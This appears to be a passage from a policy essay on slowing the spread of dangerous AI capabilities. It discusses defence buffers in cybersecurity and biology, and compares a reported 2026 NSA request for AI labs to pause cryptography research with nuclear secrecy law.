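Extending the delay from six months to nine lets a large software company (first row) fix a further seventh of the weaknesses before attackers can use the model. The same extension does almost nothing for a small hospital (second row), which would benefit more from having someone to install its updates. People who disagree about whether a short delay is worthwhile may be thinking of different defenders.

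Kapoor and Narayanan object that non-proliferation gains only months, and they argue for investing in resilience instead. The best answer is that resilience takes time to build, so a delay makes that investment worth more. They accept this in milder cases, since they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare and that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

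The buffer may still be too short. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling masks, developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and helping the owners of power grids and other vital systems rebuild their defences, though she says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Some of this would take years, while the measured lag in hacking is about half a year. She also worries that somebody will find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer suddenly without any new release. She would not be optimistic if several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

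In biology, she thought the buffer had already started to run down when she wrote in 2025. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The laboratory trial has since made that forecast look less certain. Such doubt makes the buffer hard to use, because governments have to start spending on defence before the evidence is certain. If they wait until it is, most of the buffer will have gone.

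### Nuclear secrets and the mathematics of encryption

Secrecy is the nuclear control that applies most directly to ideas. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

The law has not always kept weapons information secret. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb based on public sources and interviews. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The failure did little visible harm, because readers would still have needed fissile material to build a bomb.

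In 2026 American officials faced a similar problem, but with no such material to control. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the problem had been developing in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, that their models were advancing faster than expected in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

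The administration asked AI companies to pause cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays the New York Times' account that the NSA wanted any further work kept to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it.

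Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but did not announce a pause. They said they had told the government about the weaknesses they found, that these posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few companies.

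The reported request had much less force than the nuclear law, and no published account mentions a penalty for refusing it. Like Szilárd's attempt to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about fission, it depended on a few people agreeing. A request restricts researchers less than a law does, but the public can't easily judge this one because the agency made it in secret and the companies' findings are also secret.

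Goldwasser's objection is strong. A secret about encryption is easier to rediscover than most, because a rival needs a capable model and computing power rather than a laboratory, and the leading companies are only months apart. Secrecy can still be useful for those months because encryption, unlike a city threatened by nuclear weapons, can be replaced, and newer methods designed to resist quantum computers already exist. The NSA issued a public warning and told organisations to speed up the switch, so it was in effect using secrecy to create an adaptation buffer.

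Replacing the encryption won't protect messages that spies record before the change, which they can store until someone finds a way to read them.
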